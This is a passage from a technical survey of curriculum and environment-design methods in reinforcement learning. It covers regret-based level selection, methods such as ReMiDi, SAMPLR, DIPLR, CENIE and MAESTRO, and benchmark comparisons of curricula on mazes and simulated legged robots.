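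The "Bayesian" in the name refers to a further result. In every situation the policy can reach, it acts optimally given some set of probabilities for which level it is in, and those probabilities are updated by Bayes' rule after each new observation.

Keeping the earlier behaviour fixed can increase regret on later levels. Suppose one of the remaining mazes begins with a fork that looks just like the fork in two levels from the first game, where the agent's behaviour is already fixed as a coin toss. The agent must then toss a coin in this maze too. Beukman and colleagues therefore guarantee only the lowest worst-case regret among policies that keep the earlier behaviour.

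They show why the simpler idea of minimising regret afresh in each situation fails. In their example, an agent must bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after a signal that is right 99% of the time. If it follows the signal, it wins $98 on average on either level. A policy that knows the level wins $100, so regret is $2. But both levels are still possible after the signal arrives, so minimising the largest regret from that point on means ignoring the signal and tossing a coin, which raises regret to $100.

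### ReMiDi in practice

The algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates these games with a series of level buffers. In the maze experiments it works as follows:

1. The program runs robust PLR for 1,000 iterations, using exact regret as the score, and fills a buffer of 256 levels.
2. It starts a new buffer. Whenever the agent attempts a candidate level, the program plays the same actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compares the observations.
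3. If the whole attempt looks the same as it would on one of those levels, the program rejects the candidate. Otherwise it scores the candidate as usual.
4. The agent learns only from the parts of an attempt that it could distinguish from all the earlier levels.
5. After another 1,000 iterations the program starts the next buffer, up to a total of four.

Beukman and colleagues first tested the idea in a game with six levels, grouped into three pairs. The two levels in each pair look alike, but the better of the agent's two actions differs between them. Calculated from the published rewards, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 1.0 on one pair and 0.175 on each of the others. Ordinary regret training quickly reached the optimum on the first pair, but then almost stopped sampling the other two and never reached the optimum on them. ReMiDi reached the optimum on all three pairs.

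In the maze experiment, half of all newly generated levels were T-mazes with an invisible goal, where a correct turn earned 1 and a wrong turn earned −1. The agent can only guess, which earns 0 on average, so regret is 1.0 and training can't reduce it. In an ordinary maze regret is at most about 0.9, and Beukman and colleagues treat all of it as removable. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi sampled T-mazes at first, then moved on and solved more of the test mazes. When the researchers instead blanked out the agent's view on half of the new levels, robust PLR trained almost entirely on the blank ones. It still solved many test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi.

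The clearest case is a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. On visible levels, the agent sees which lever is correct and gets a reward of 1 for pulling it or −1 for pulling another. On hidden levels, it has to guess, and the rewards are 10 and −10. A random guess averages about −9.7, so its regret is about 19.7, while regret on a visible level can't exceed 2. Robust PLR therefore trained almost exclusively on hidden levels and failed on visible ones. ReMiDi got every visible level right. Both methods guessed correctly about one time in 64 on the hidden levels, and both produced minimax regret policies.

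In a final experiment, simulated robots had to either walk despite disturbances or guess a hidden action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives the average return over ten training runs for walking without disturbances.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Lowest-return adversary | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

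These experiments show that stagnation can happen, but not how common it is. Beukman and colleagues designed the levels to cause it, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In most of those, one policy can do well on every level. Ordinary mazes have a mild form of the problem, because the agent loses time searching for the goal, while the best policy for that maze goes straight to it.

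They also suggest that imperfect regret estimates make stagnation less likely, but this isn't reliable, because MaxMC and learnability both overrate the fork, as they do the door that opens half the time. Once the agent has guessed right, MaxMC scores the fork 0.5, the same as exact regret, and learnability gives it the highest possible score.

ReMiDi also requires a lot of computation. By the fourth buffer, it must simulate up to 768 earlier levels alongside each candidate. The theory requires an equilibrium for every game, and there could be as many games as levels, but the implementation stops after a fixed number of iterations and buffers. It also trains a single network, so later updates can damage behaviour that is supposed to stay fixed.

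Comparing observations in this way requires a deterministic environment. For environments with chance events, Beukman and colleagues suggest making the random seed part of the level, or learning a model of which situations can arise on earlier levels. But including the seed turns luck into unavoidable regret, as with the coin that places the goal at the fork.

### When the generator changes the odds

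An agent that has to guess should take the odds into account. If the goal is on the left nine times out of ten in real use, the agent should always turn left, but a minimax-regret policy turns left only half the time. More generally, an agent learns the wrong odds for a chance event if the generator oversamples some of its outcomes. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* shows that this affects the best policy only if the agent can't work out the outcome before it has to act, so oversampling icy roads does no harm if the driver can see the ice.

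One of that paper's experiments ends with a choice between an apple and a banana. Only one is correct on each level, and the agent can't tell which. A correct apple is worth 3 and a correct banana 10. The apple is correct 70% of the time, but always choosing the banana is better because it earns $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ on average, while always choosing the apple earns $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$.

Suppose a generator makes the apple correct on 80% of training levels. The apple then earns an average of 2.4 in training and the banana 2, so the agent learns to choose the apple and gets 2.1 in real use instead of 3. Maximizing regret can shift the odds in this way. While the agent chooses the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the generator picks apple levels. Once the agent switches to the apple, its regret on banana levels is 10, so the generator switches to those. At equilibrium,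 the agent would choose the banana 77% of the time and earn about 2.79 in real use.

The simplest correction is to let the generator control everything except the chance event. In the experiment, the agent had to get through up to eight rooms with locked doors to reach the fruit. Robust PLR did worst because its generator kept changing which fruit was the better choice. When the program always drew the correct fruit at the true odds and the generator chose only the rooms, agents solved longer sequences of rooms and learned to choose the banana. Agents trained on random levels plateaued at an average return of about 1.

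This correction has a cost when the chance event matters throughout the attempt. A generator that can't add ice can't give the agent extra practice on it. SAMPLR, the paper's main method, keeps the biased levels but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step:

1. The agent observes its situation on the level the generator chose, which may have far more ice than usual, and picks an action.
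2. The program uses the true odds and everything the agent has observed so far to work out how likely each possible arrangement of ice is. It draws one arrangement at random with those probabilities.
3. A second simulator starts from the same physical state, but with the newly drawn ice, and carries out the action.
4. The agent learns from the reward and next state in the second simulator.

On the fruit levels, this means redrawing the correct fruit just before the reward, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The agent then learns from average rewards of 2.1 and 3, whatever the generator does.

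With ice, the agent's observations also affect the odds. Suppose 5% of roads are icy in real use but the generator makes half of them icy, and a car skids at the first bend on 80% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. After a skid, the chance of ice is about 30% in real use but 89% on the generator's levels. SAMPLR uses the 30% figure, so the agent still practises recovering from skids without learning to treat nearly every skid as a sign of ice.

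The driving experiment used invisible, frictionless patches of ice. Under the true distribution, ice covered about 6% of each track on average. The table gives average returns on Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test track | Random levels | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
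| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as the simpler correction under normal conditions and better on very icy tracks. Robust PLR's bias unexpectedly gave the agent less ice than random sampling did, probably because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and therefore more room for regret.

SAMPLR needs the true probabilities, or at least a good estimate of them, and a simulator it can reset to any state. In the driving experiment, the second simulator was a perfect copy and the program calculated the probabilities exactly, so the results don't show how well SAMPLR works with a learned model.

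Correct odds don't prevent stagnation either. An agent that rightly turns left at every fork has a regret of 1 on any level with the goal on the right, so a generator using exact regret would pick such a level every time. Beukman and colleagues point out that SAMPLR assumes the generator covers every level that can occur in real use. This assumption fails if the generator samples only levels with unavoidable regret.

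### Near-duplicates and novelty

The T-mazes also show how a buffer can fill up with near-copies of one level. Their boundaries varied at random, so each maze counted as a new level even though they all played identically. Levels that play alike tend to have similar regret, so a buffer that scores each level separately can keep many of them. This can happen even when the regret is removable. Li, Varakantham and Li (2023) argue in *Generalization through Diversity* that training on one of two very similar levels makes the other redundant.

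Their method, DIPLR, compares levels by what the agent does on them. It records the states the agent visits and the actions it takes, then calculates the Wasserstein distance between the records from two levels. For records of equal length, this is the smallest average difference that can be achieved by pairing up their entries. A level's diversity score is its distance to the nearest other level in the buffer, and its replay probability is a weighted average of two probabilities, one based on diversity and the other on estimated regret. Comparing the levels' settings would be less reliable because the same settings can produce quite different terrain, for example in the walking task.

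DIPLR beat robust PLR by more than 20% on test mazes. Using only diversity, without a regret score, it still matched or beat robust PLR in mazes, walking and car racing. Both methods estimated regret with positive value loss, so these results may reflect weaknesses in that estimate as much as the value of diversity.

DIPLR compares a level only with others now in the buffer, so a level can count as diverse although the agent practised something very similar an hour ago. It is also slow, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the buffer size. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, address both problems with CENIE. Their program fits a probability model, a mixture of Gaussians, to the states and actions from the agent's recent training. If $X_\theta$ is the set of state-action pairs from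 an attempt at level $\theta$, the level's novelty is

$$-\frac{1}{|X_\theta|}\sum_{x \in X_\theta} \log p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's probability density at $x$. The score is high when the level leads the agent into situations that have been rare in its recent training. As in DIPLR, the program combines novelty with estimated regret to set the replay probability.

Adding CENIE to robust PLR raised success on mazes of 51 by 51 tiles from below 10% to nearly 50%, over five training runs. In the walking task, it increased the share of possible states and actions the agent encountered from 43% to 55% for robust PLR and from 43% to 48% for ACCEL. ACCEL replayed harder terrain with CENIE than without it. Teoh and colleagues suggest that novelty counters stagnation, but they didn't measure whether the easier terrain had unavoidable regret.

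Novelty would only partly help in the forked-corridor example. The forks soon become familiar, so the mazes get a larger share of replay, but the forks keep the share that depends on regret. Novelty also doesn't measure whether a level is solvable, so a sealed maze with an unusual layout would score highly until the agent got used to it.

The PATH method, from *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026), arranges levels in a graph from easier to harder. It first follows random routes through the graph for variety, and only later concentrates on levels with high estimated regret. Liu and Chen argue that regret is a poor guide early on because it is high almost everywhere, so following it keeps sending the agent back to the same small region.

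*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that work from images and text. In its experiments, adding more kinds of environment while keeping total computing the same sometimes made agents worse. Its selection method scores an environment higher if it exercises new abilities, and lower if it resembles those already chosen or pulls the agent's training in a conflicting direction. The method kept 30 of 200 environments, and agents trained on those 30 could outperform agents trained on all 200.

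## Comparisons on equal training budgets

Most of the results so far come from researchers who introduced a method and chose how to test it. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls random sampling the default way to train a reinforcement-learning agent, so more elaborate generators have to beat it on the same training budget. Researchers measure that budget in different ways, and the choice of measure can change which method performs best.

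### What counts as the same budget

Comparisons often give each method the same number of policy updates. This favours methods that also run attempts without learning from them. Suppose a program chooses replay 80% of the time, updates its policy only on replayed levels, and scores a batch of edited levels after every replay, as ACCEL does. For every 100 updates, it also runs 25 batches of new levels and 100 batches of edited ones. In total, it simulates 225 batches, while random sampling simulates 100.

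Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) count every simulated step in *JaxUED*, a software library that reimplements the main methods. They point out that earlier code for PAIRED counted only the protagonist's steps and left out the antagonist's. Counting all steps favours random sampling, which learns from every step it simulates.

Equal steps don't mean equal computing time either. In Coward and colleagues' experiments, random sampling took 1.5 hours to run about 246 million steps, while ACCEL and robust PLR took 1.0 hour because they skip many policy updates. In 1.5 hours, those two methods could have trained for 50% more steps.

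Tuning is harder to equalise. Coward and colleagues gave all methods the same network and the same shared settings, but settings that suit random sampling may not suit PAIRED. In earlier work, the best settings for PAIRED varied between environments.

Results also depend on the starting levels. ACCEL usually begins with simple levels, while the random baseline uses the full range of difficulty from the first step. In Parker-Holder and colleagues' walking task, starting with simple levels accounted for more than half of ACCEL's lead over robust PLR.

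### Random mazes in two reimplementations

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) compared the methods after 30,000 policy updates each in *minimax*, an earlier library. The table shows the success rates they reported on unseen mazes alongside those from JaxUED. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Source | Random levels | PAIRED | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
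| Coward and colleagues, up to 60 walls | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Coward and colleagues, up to 25 walls | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.46 | – |

In the first row, replay and editing perform far better than random sampling. In the second, the gap between random sampling and ACCEL is smaller than the variation between runs, even though ACCEL and PAIRED used extra steps there to match the older way of counting. With a limit of 25 walls, random sampling performs better.

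Random sampling did better in JaxUED than in minimax, and robust PLR did worse. Random sampling may have improved because JaxUED continues an unfinished attempt after a policy update, while some earlier code abandoned it and started a new batch of levels. Robust PLR's lower score may be partly due to the different step counts. Coward and colleagues also quote lower minimax scores, 0.70 for robust PLR and 0.73 for ACCEL, perhaps from another version of the paper.

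Raising the wall limit from 25 to 60 improved random sampling by 0.15. At 60 walls, no method in JaxUED beat random sampling by more than 0.03, so the range of levels mattered more than the rule for choosing among them.

The result from minimax still matters when time is scarcer than simulation steps, because the extra attempts add little time on a fast parallel simulator. Jiang and colleagues also wrote versions of robust PLR and ACCEL that run new, replayed and edited levels in parallel. These solved 80% and 78% of the test mazes, compared with 55% for random sampling, and took about the same time, three hours.

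### Fourteen curricula on five robots

In the broadest comparison, a preprint, Gilewicz and colleagues test fourteen curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. The robots are Wrocław University of Science and Technology's W01-TEK, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour and Boston Dynamics' Spot. They trained each combination of curriculum and robot five times, for a total of 350 runs.

A level is a patch of terrain defined by eight numbers and a random seed. The numbers set the slope, the height and width of stairs, the height and spacing of bumps, the height and size of blocks, and the width of gaps. Another number, the difficulty, scales the whole terrain towards flat ground, so at difficulty 0.25 a block 6 cm high becomes 1.5 cm high. An attempt succeeds if the robot never falls and ends at least a set distance from its start. That distance is about a metre, scaled to the robot's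 size.

All fourteen curricula trained the same kind of network with the same learning algorithm, PPO. This standard method limits how far each update can change the policy. W01-TEK trained for 300 million steps and the other robots for a billion. Attempts used only for scoring counted towards this budget, but attempts by PAIRED's antagonist did not, so PAIRED and its variants simulated twice as many steps and took almost twice as long.

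One curriculum comes from robotics practice, where Rudin and colleagues introduced it in 2021. It works as follows:

1. The program draws 256 random terrains and keeps them for the whole run. Each starts at a difficulty between 0 and 0.5.
2. In every round, 32 copies of the robot attempt each terrain, and the policy learns from all the attempts.
3. If at least half of the copies succeed, that terrain's difficulty rises by 0.1. If they cover less than half the distance they were told to walk, it falls by 0.1.
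4. A terrain that passes full difficulty returns to a random one.

This method needs no estimate of regret and no solvability check. If a terrain is impossible at full difficulty, the robots practise an easier version. But someone has to know in advance how to make a level easier, which is simple for the height of a block but much harder for the layout of a maze.

Gilewicz and colleagues tested the final policies on random terrain at difficulties 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and on a set of stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks that appeared in no training curriculum. For each robot and test set, they formed a top group of the method with the best average and every method not significantly below it. With five robots and four test sets, there were 20 top groups.

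| Curriculum | Training levels | Top groups, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | new terrain from the whole range | 0 |
| Random, easy | the same, at difficulty 0.1 | 4 |
| Random, mixed | the same, at a random difficulty | 7 |
| Success-driven terrain curriculum | difficulty follows success | 13 |
| Robust PLR | full-difficulty terrain, replayed by positive value loss | 0 |
| Robust PLR with learnability | the same, with a different score | 5 |
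| ACCEL | easy terrain, edited and replayed | 11 |
| ACCEL, enlarged edits | edits also push terrain away from flat | 5 |
| ACCEL, enlarged edits, learnability | the same, with a different score | 4 |
| ACCEL, learning progress | as ACCEL, with a different score | 7 |
| PAIRED | terrain from a trained generator | 1 |
| PAIRED, one-way cloning | the same | 0 |
| PAIRED, two-way cloning | the same | 7 |
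| PAIRED with ACCEL's editing | easy terrain, edited, scored by two agents | 5 |

No curriculum was in every top group. The success-driven curriculum was in all four top groups for Go1 and Barkour but in none for Spot. PAIRED was in only one top group, for Spot on random terrain at difficulty 0.25, where all fourteen methods scored between 14.1% and 17.9%.

### Is the easy start enough?

Two of the random curricula are controls that sample easy or mixed terrain without scoring or storing anything, so they show how much a robot gains from easier practice alone. Each cell below gives the percentage success rate on random terrain at difficulty 0.25, then on held-out terrain.

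| Curriculum | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 |
| Random, easy | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 |
| Random, mixed | 89.9 / 58.5 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 16.2 / 11.8 |
| Success-driven | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 |
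| Robust PLR | 86.9 / 55.1 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 |
| PAIRED | 81.7 / 50.4 | 28.9 / 37.3 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 23.0 / 27.1 | 17.6 / 14.9 |

On random terrain, easy sampling came within 0.3 points of ACCEL on W01-TEK and averaged higher than ACCEL on Go1, Go2 and Barkour. On those four robots, the easy start alone could explain nearly all of ACCEL's advantage over full-difficulty sampling. On held-out terrain, ACCEL beat easy sampling on every robot, by 2 to 10 points. Mixed sampling was a stronger control there, scoring slightly higher than ACCEL on W01-TEK and 3 to 6 points lower on the other robots.

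Training on easy terrain also helped at full difficulty, so the easy curriculum's success at difficulty 0.25 may not be due only to the test being closer to its training terrain. Go1 policies trained only at difficulty 0.1 succeeded on 13.2% of full-difficulty terrain, compared with 3.9% for policies trained at full difficulty. A robot that falls almost immediately on hard terrain probably learns little from it, whereas on gentle ground it can at least learn to walk.

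The success-driven curriculum and mixed sampling use the same range of difficulties, but only the curriculum responds to the robot's performance. On Barkour, this raised success from 36.4% to 60.1% on random terrain and from 34.2% to 42.8% on held-out terrain. On W01-TEK and Spot, the two methods were within about two points of each other.

Putting easier levels first doesn't always help much. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compares a designed sequence of six environments with 30 random sequences of the same length. Agents trained on the designed sequence always succeeded on the target environment. Sorting the random sequences by complexity raised their average success only slightly, and results still varied widely. However, the designed sequence contained different environments from the random ones, so its advantage may not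 come from their order.

### How far to trust the rankings

Counting how often a method makes the top group is a rough way to compare methods. With five training runs, a method can make the top group because its results vary too much for any difference to be significant. On W01-TEK's random terrain, PAIRED with two-way cloning made the top group with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4 points, while easy sampling missed it with an average of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

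The significance tests are also not corrected for multiple comparisons. Comparing the best of fourteen methods with the other thirteen on 20 test sets takes 260 tests. If all the methods were equally good, about 13 of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The 20 sets aren't independent, since the random terrains at difficulties 0.25 and 0.5 are the same terrains shrunk by different amounts.

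Gilewicz and colleagues chose the terrain ranges on W01-TEK so that full-difficulty terrain would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for that robot. The best method solved 43.5% of this terrain on W01-TEK, but only 19.1% on Go1 and no more than 5% on Go2, Barkour or Spot, so full-difficulty sampling was at a disadvantage on those four robots. On W01-TEK, it was only 6.7 points behind the best method at difficulty 0.25, which makes the result easier to reconcile with JaxUED's.

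Gilewicz and colleagues also report success rates on only the full-difficulty terrains that at least one of a robot's 70 policies had solved in a separate set of attempts. Comparing these rates with the overall rates implies that about 90% of the terrains were solved by at least one policy on Go1, but fewer than 60% on Barkour. The remaining terrains may be impossible or just too hard for every policy trained so far.

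Robots can fail for reasons unrelated to the terrain. Each robot must follow a random command for speed and turning, and a robot told to turn may walk in an arc and finish too close to its start to count as a success. Even if they followed every command perfectly, Go1 and Go2 would succeed on only about 70% of levels, and Spot on 62%. This may distort the learnability scores, since a 62% success rate gives a learnability of 0.24, almost the maximum, even on terrain the robot has mastered.

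The experiments cover one learning algorithm at one budget per robot, entirely in simulation. On Go1 and Barkour, success was still rising when training stopped, so longer runs might change the ranking of the methods. In some Go2 runs, the robot never learned to walk. The learnability version of robust PLR only approximates Sampling for Learnability, because it keeps PLR's buffer instead of rebuilding it from a large random sample.

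Even with these limits, the results show that the best method on one test set may not be the best on another. On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the curriculum that did best on random terrain at difficulty 0.25 was not the best on held-out terrain. On Barkour, the learning-progress version of ACCEL scored 59.0% on random terrain, against 60.1% for the success-driven curriculum, but fell 12.7 points behind it on the held-out set.

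### Which early claims held up

Comparing robust PLR with full-difficulty sampling gives some evidence that selecting levels can improve on random sampling. Both methods draw from the same terrain, so neither has an easier start. At difficulty 0.25, robust PLR was significantly better on Go1 and Barkour, although it used about a fifth of its steps to score levels. It was not significantly better on the other three robots, and it had no advantage in JaxUED's mazes.

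ACCEL again outperformed robust PLR, with higher averages on all five robots and both test sets in the table above. Because ACCEL starts with easy terrain and robust PLR doesn't, the comparison doesn't show how much the editing contributed. Li and colleagues still chose ACCEL as their main baseline in 2026 because of its leading performance, but noted that random sampling gives strong results without a trained teacher.

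PAIRED's early advantage over random levels has been much less reliable. It reappeared in minimax, where PAIRED had twice as many simulated steps, but not in JaxUED. On the robots, PAIRED did worse than full-difficulty sampling on both test sets for W01-TEK and Go2. It did better on held-out terrain for the other three robots, again with twice as many simulated steps. The one-way cloning fix changed PAIRED's success rate on random terrain by at most 1.3 percentage points. Two-way cloning had the highest success rate on every Spot test, including 23.2% on held-out terrain, but on Go2 it succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts on flat ground.

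## Levels that contain other agents

A level may also contain co-players, meaning opponents or partners, and the best return then depends on what they do. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, extend the model of Dennis and colleagues to cover this case. If $V_\theta(\pi, \sigma)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ on layout $\theta$ when the co-player follows policy $\sigma$, the agent's regret is

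$$\max_{\pi'} V_\theta(\pi', \sigma) - V_\theta(\pi, \sigma)$$

The co-player's policy appears in both terms. While that policy is fixed, it is part of the environment, so a level consists of a layout and a co-player.

Whether a level is solvable also depends on both the layout and the co-player. A co-player who stands still in a narrow corridor blocks it, although a shortest-path search on the layout would still find a route. In a wide hall, the agent could walk around the same co-player. A failure report therefore has to specify the co-player as well as the layout.

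### Choosing the layout and the partner together

Suppose an agent has learned to stop and wait whenever a partner comes near. The generator can choose between two layouts and between two partners, one that also waits and one that pushes ahead.

| Layout | Partner | Best return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | waits | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Corridor | pushes ahead | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
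| Hall | waits | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Hall | pushes ahead | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Regret is highest in the corridor with the partner who waits, where both stand still. A generator that chose the layout and the partner separately would pick the hall, where regret averages 0.40, over the corridor, where it averages 0.35. It would also pick the partner who waits, with an average regret of 0.45, over the one who pushes ahead, with an average of 0.30. The resulting level is the hall with the waiting partner, where regret is only 0.3.

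With two layouts and two partners, choosing each separately always gets at least one right, but with more options both choices can be wrong. Samvelyan and colleagues give an example with four layouts and three opponents, in which choosing separately leads to a pair with a regret of 0.4. The best pair has a different layout and a different opponent, and its regret is 0.6.

### MAESTRO: a level buffer for each past opponent

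In competitive games, agents often train by self-play, that is, against copies of themselves. This causes trouble for prioritized level replay because the opponent keeps changing. A regret score stored a million steps ago describes a game against an opponent that no longer exists. MAESTRO avoids this by freezing its opponents:

1. The program keeps copies of the agent from earlier in training. Each copy has its own buffer of up to 1,000 layouts.
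2. Before an attempt, the program finds the copy whose buffer contains the highest estimated regret and usually picks it as the opponent. Every other copy keeps a small chance of selection. With five copies and the published settings, the top one has a 92% chance and each of the others 2%.
3. The agent then plays that copy under the rules of robust PLR. Half of the time the program replays a layout from the copy's buffer, and otherwise it scores a new random one.
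4. At intervals, the program freezes a new copy of the agent and adds it to the collection with an empty buffer.

Old scores still go out of date, but only because the agent itself changes, as it does in a single-agent maze. Keeping old opponents also makes the agent less likely to forget how to beat them.

The regret estimates are MaxMC in one game and positive value loss in the other. A frozen opponent can still choose its actions at random, so luck can inflate these estimates, as it does on the level with the unreliable door.

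### What MAESTRO's equilibrium result assumes

Samvelyan and colleagues also give a theorem for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. According to their theorem, if both players can see everything and training reaches an equilibrium, the agent plays a Nash equilibrium strategy on every layout in the curriculum. If the players see only part of the layout, the result instead applies to a game in which the opponent knows the layout in advance and the agent doesn't.

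The proof treats the opponent that maximizes the agent's regret as the one that does best against the agent. These can differ. Suppose an opponent can play strongly or weakly, and the agent can attack or hide, with these returns for the agent:

| Agent's choice | Opponent plays strongly | Opponent plays weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | −1 | 1 |
| Hide | −0.8 | 0 |

The opponent does better by playing strongly whatever the agent does, so the agent hides in the only Nash equilibrium. But the agent's regret for attacking is at most 0.2, while its regret for hiding is 1 if the opponent plays weakly, so the minimax regret policy attacks with probability 5/6. This is again the difference between Wald's rule and Savage's rule. The theorem holds only under the added assumption that each opponent plays as well as possible against the current agent. MAESTRO's opponents are old copies of the agent,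 so nothing ensures that they do. The paper also does not establish when training would reach an equilibrium.

### Laser tag and car racing

The first test game was LaserTag, where two agents in a grid try to hit each other with a light beam. A hit gives the shooter a reward of 1 and the other agent −1, and ends the game. The random generator produced grids from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15 tiles, with walls on up to half of them. Some of these grids kept the two agents completely apart. In the second game, two cars race around a closed track. The first car to reach each stretch of track earns a reward and the second earns half as much, so this game isn't zero-sum and the theorem doesn't cover it.

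The researchers compared MAESTRO with six combinations of older methods, each pairing one of two ways to choose layouts with one of three ways to choose opponents. Layouts came from random sampling or from robust PLR. The opponent was the current agent, a past copy chosen uniformly at random, or a past copy chosen with a preference for those hardest to beat. The researchers trained ten agents per method for LaserTag and five for racing, then had the agents play each other on 13 LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks, all designed by people. Each pair of methods played 6,500 games of LaserTag and 2,625 races.

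MAESTRO had the highest average return in both tournaments, and in racing it beat each of the six other methods head to head. In LaserTag, the self-play methods led early in training, but MAESTRO later overtook them. In a comparison on four LaserTag levels and three racing tracks, MAESTRO's agents also beat specialists that had trained for the same number of updates on only the layout being played.

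Two further results support choosing layouts and opponents jointly. The researchers measured a trained agent's estimated regret on 16 random layouts against every stored opponent. As in the small example, choosing the layout and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, missed the pair with the highest regret. MAESTRO also did worse when it picked opponents at random or by how often they won, instead of by regret.

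The opponents also affected which layouts the program chose. In LaserTag, it first moved towards larger grids with more walls. After stronger opponents joined the collection, large mazes produced less regret, and the program turned to smaller grids with many walls, where the agents met sooner and more often.

All of these scores are relative to agents from the same experiment. They show that MAESTRO's agents were stronger than the others, but not how well MAESTRO's agents would do against a skilled player trained another way.

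### Four robots on one map

Rutherford and colleagues also tested learnability with several robots in JaxNav, their navigation simulator. Four robots shared a map, each with its own goal, and all of them learned at the same time. Half of each robot's reward came from its own result and the rest from the team's. The program scored a map by adding up the robots' separate learnabilities:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i\,(1-p_i)$$

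where $p_i$ is the success rate of robot $i$. The highest possible score is 1, when every robot succeeds half the time. For the methods based on regret estimates, the program averaged the four robots' scores.

The researchers ran each training method five times and tested the resulting policies on 100 random maps with four robots, and on hand-designed maps with one, two, four or ten. Sampling for Learnability did best on both sets. PLR and ACCEL did no better than training on random maps. All methods made the same number of policy updates, but Sampling for Learnability took about 25 hours on one type of graphics card, compared with 18 for ACCEL. The researchers did not test exact regret, which had done well with a single robot, because regret is hard to measure when four robots affect each other's results.

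For the random test maps, the researchers checked solvability by confirming that each robot had a path to its goal. This doesn't show that all four can succeed together. Suppose two robots start at opposite ends of a corridor with no side passages, and each has its goal at the other end. Each would have a clear path if it were alone, but the robots are half a metre wide and the corridor may be only one metre wide, so they could pass only with no gap between them or the walls. If the test set included such a map, the robots' failure on it would not indicate a weakness in their policy. To show that the whole team can solve a map, a tester would need a planner that searches for all four paths together, or another team that has completed the map.

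Adding up learnabilities can also hide a conflict. Suppose two robots reach a doorway together and only one has time to get through and finish. If each goes first half the time, each has a success rate of 0.5, and together they add 0.5 to the map's score, the maximum for two robots. But one of them fails on every attempt, and no training can change that. Rutherford and colleagues found that their method sometimes selected maps on which not every robot could reach its goal. They consider these maps useful for training because the other robots can still learn from them. In testing, each such map would need a separate check.

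### Partners that sabotage the task

A program can also generate the partners themselves. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to do this for ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met. It trains new partners with whom the current agent does much worse than the best possible teammate would.

A partner who ruins the task for everyone produces no regret, just like a sealed maze. But regret can still favour a bad partner over a good one, as a small game from the paper shows. The team's reward depends on the agent's action, A or B, and the partner's, X or Y:

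| Agent's action | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

An agent that always plays B has a regret of 0 with a partner who plays X and 1 with a partner who plays Y. A generator that seeks high regret therefore produces the partner who plays Y. No teammate can earn more than 1 with that partner.

One remedy is to add the best achievable return to the generator's reward, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The partner who plays Y is then worth $1 + \lambda$ and the one who plays X is worth $5\lambda$, so the generator prefers X once $\lambda$ exceeds one quarter. Wang and colleagues prove a general lower bound. If $R^{max}$ is the highest return any partner can achieve with its ideal teammate, and $R^{min}$ is the lowest return any partner can give the current agent, the generated partner can achieve at least

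$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1} R^{max} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1} R^{min}$$

with its own ideal teammate.

This bound isn't enough, because a partner can react to what the agent does. Another game in the paper lasts five steps. At each step, the team earns 1 if both players choose heads or both choose tails, and 0 if one chooses heads and the other tails. Either player can also choose sabotage, which costs the team 1 and ends the game. Suppose the agent always chooses tails and could have either of two partners. The steady partner always chooses heads, while the saboteur chooses heads until its teammate chooses tails, and then chooses sabotage.

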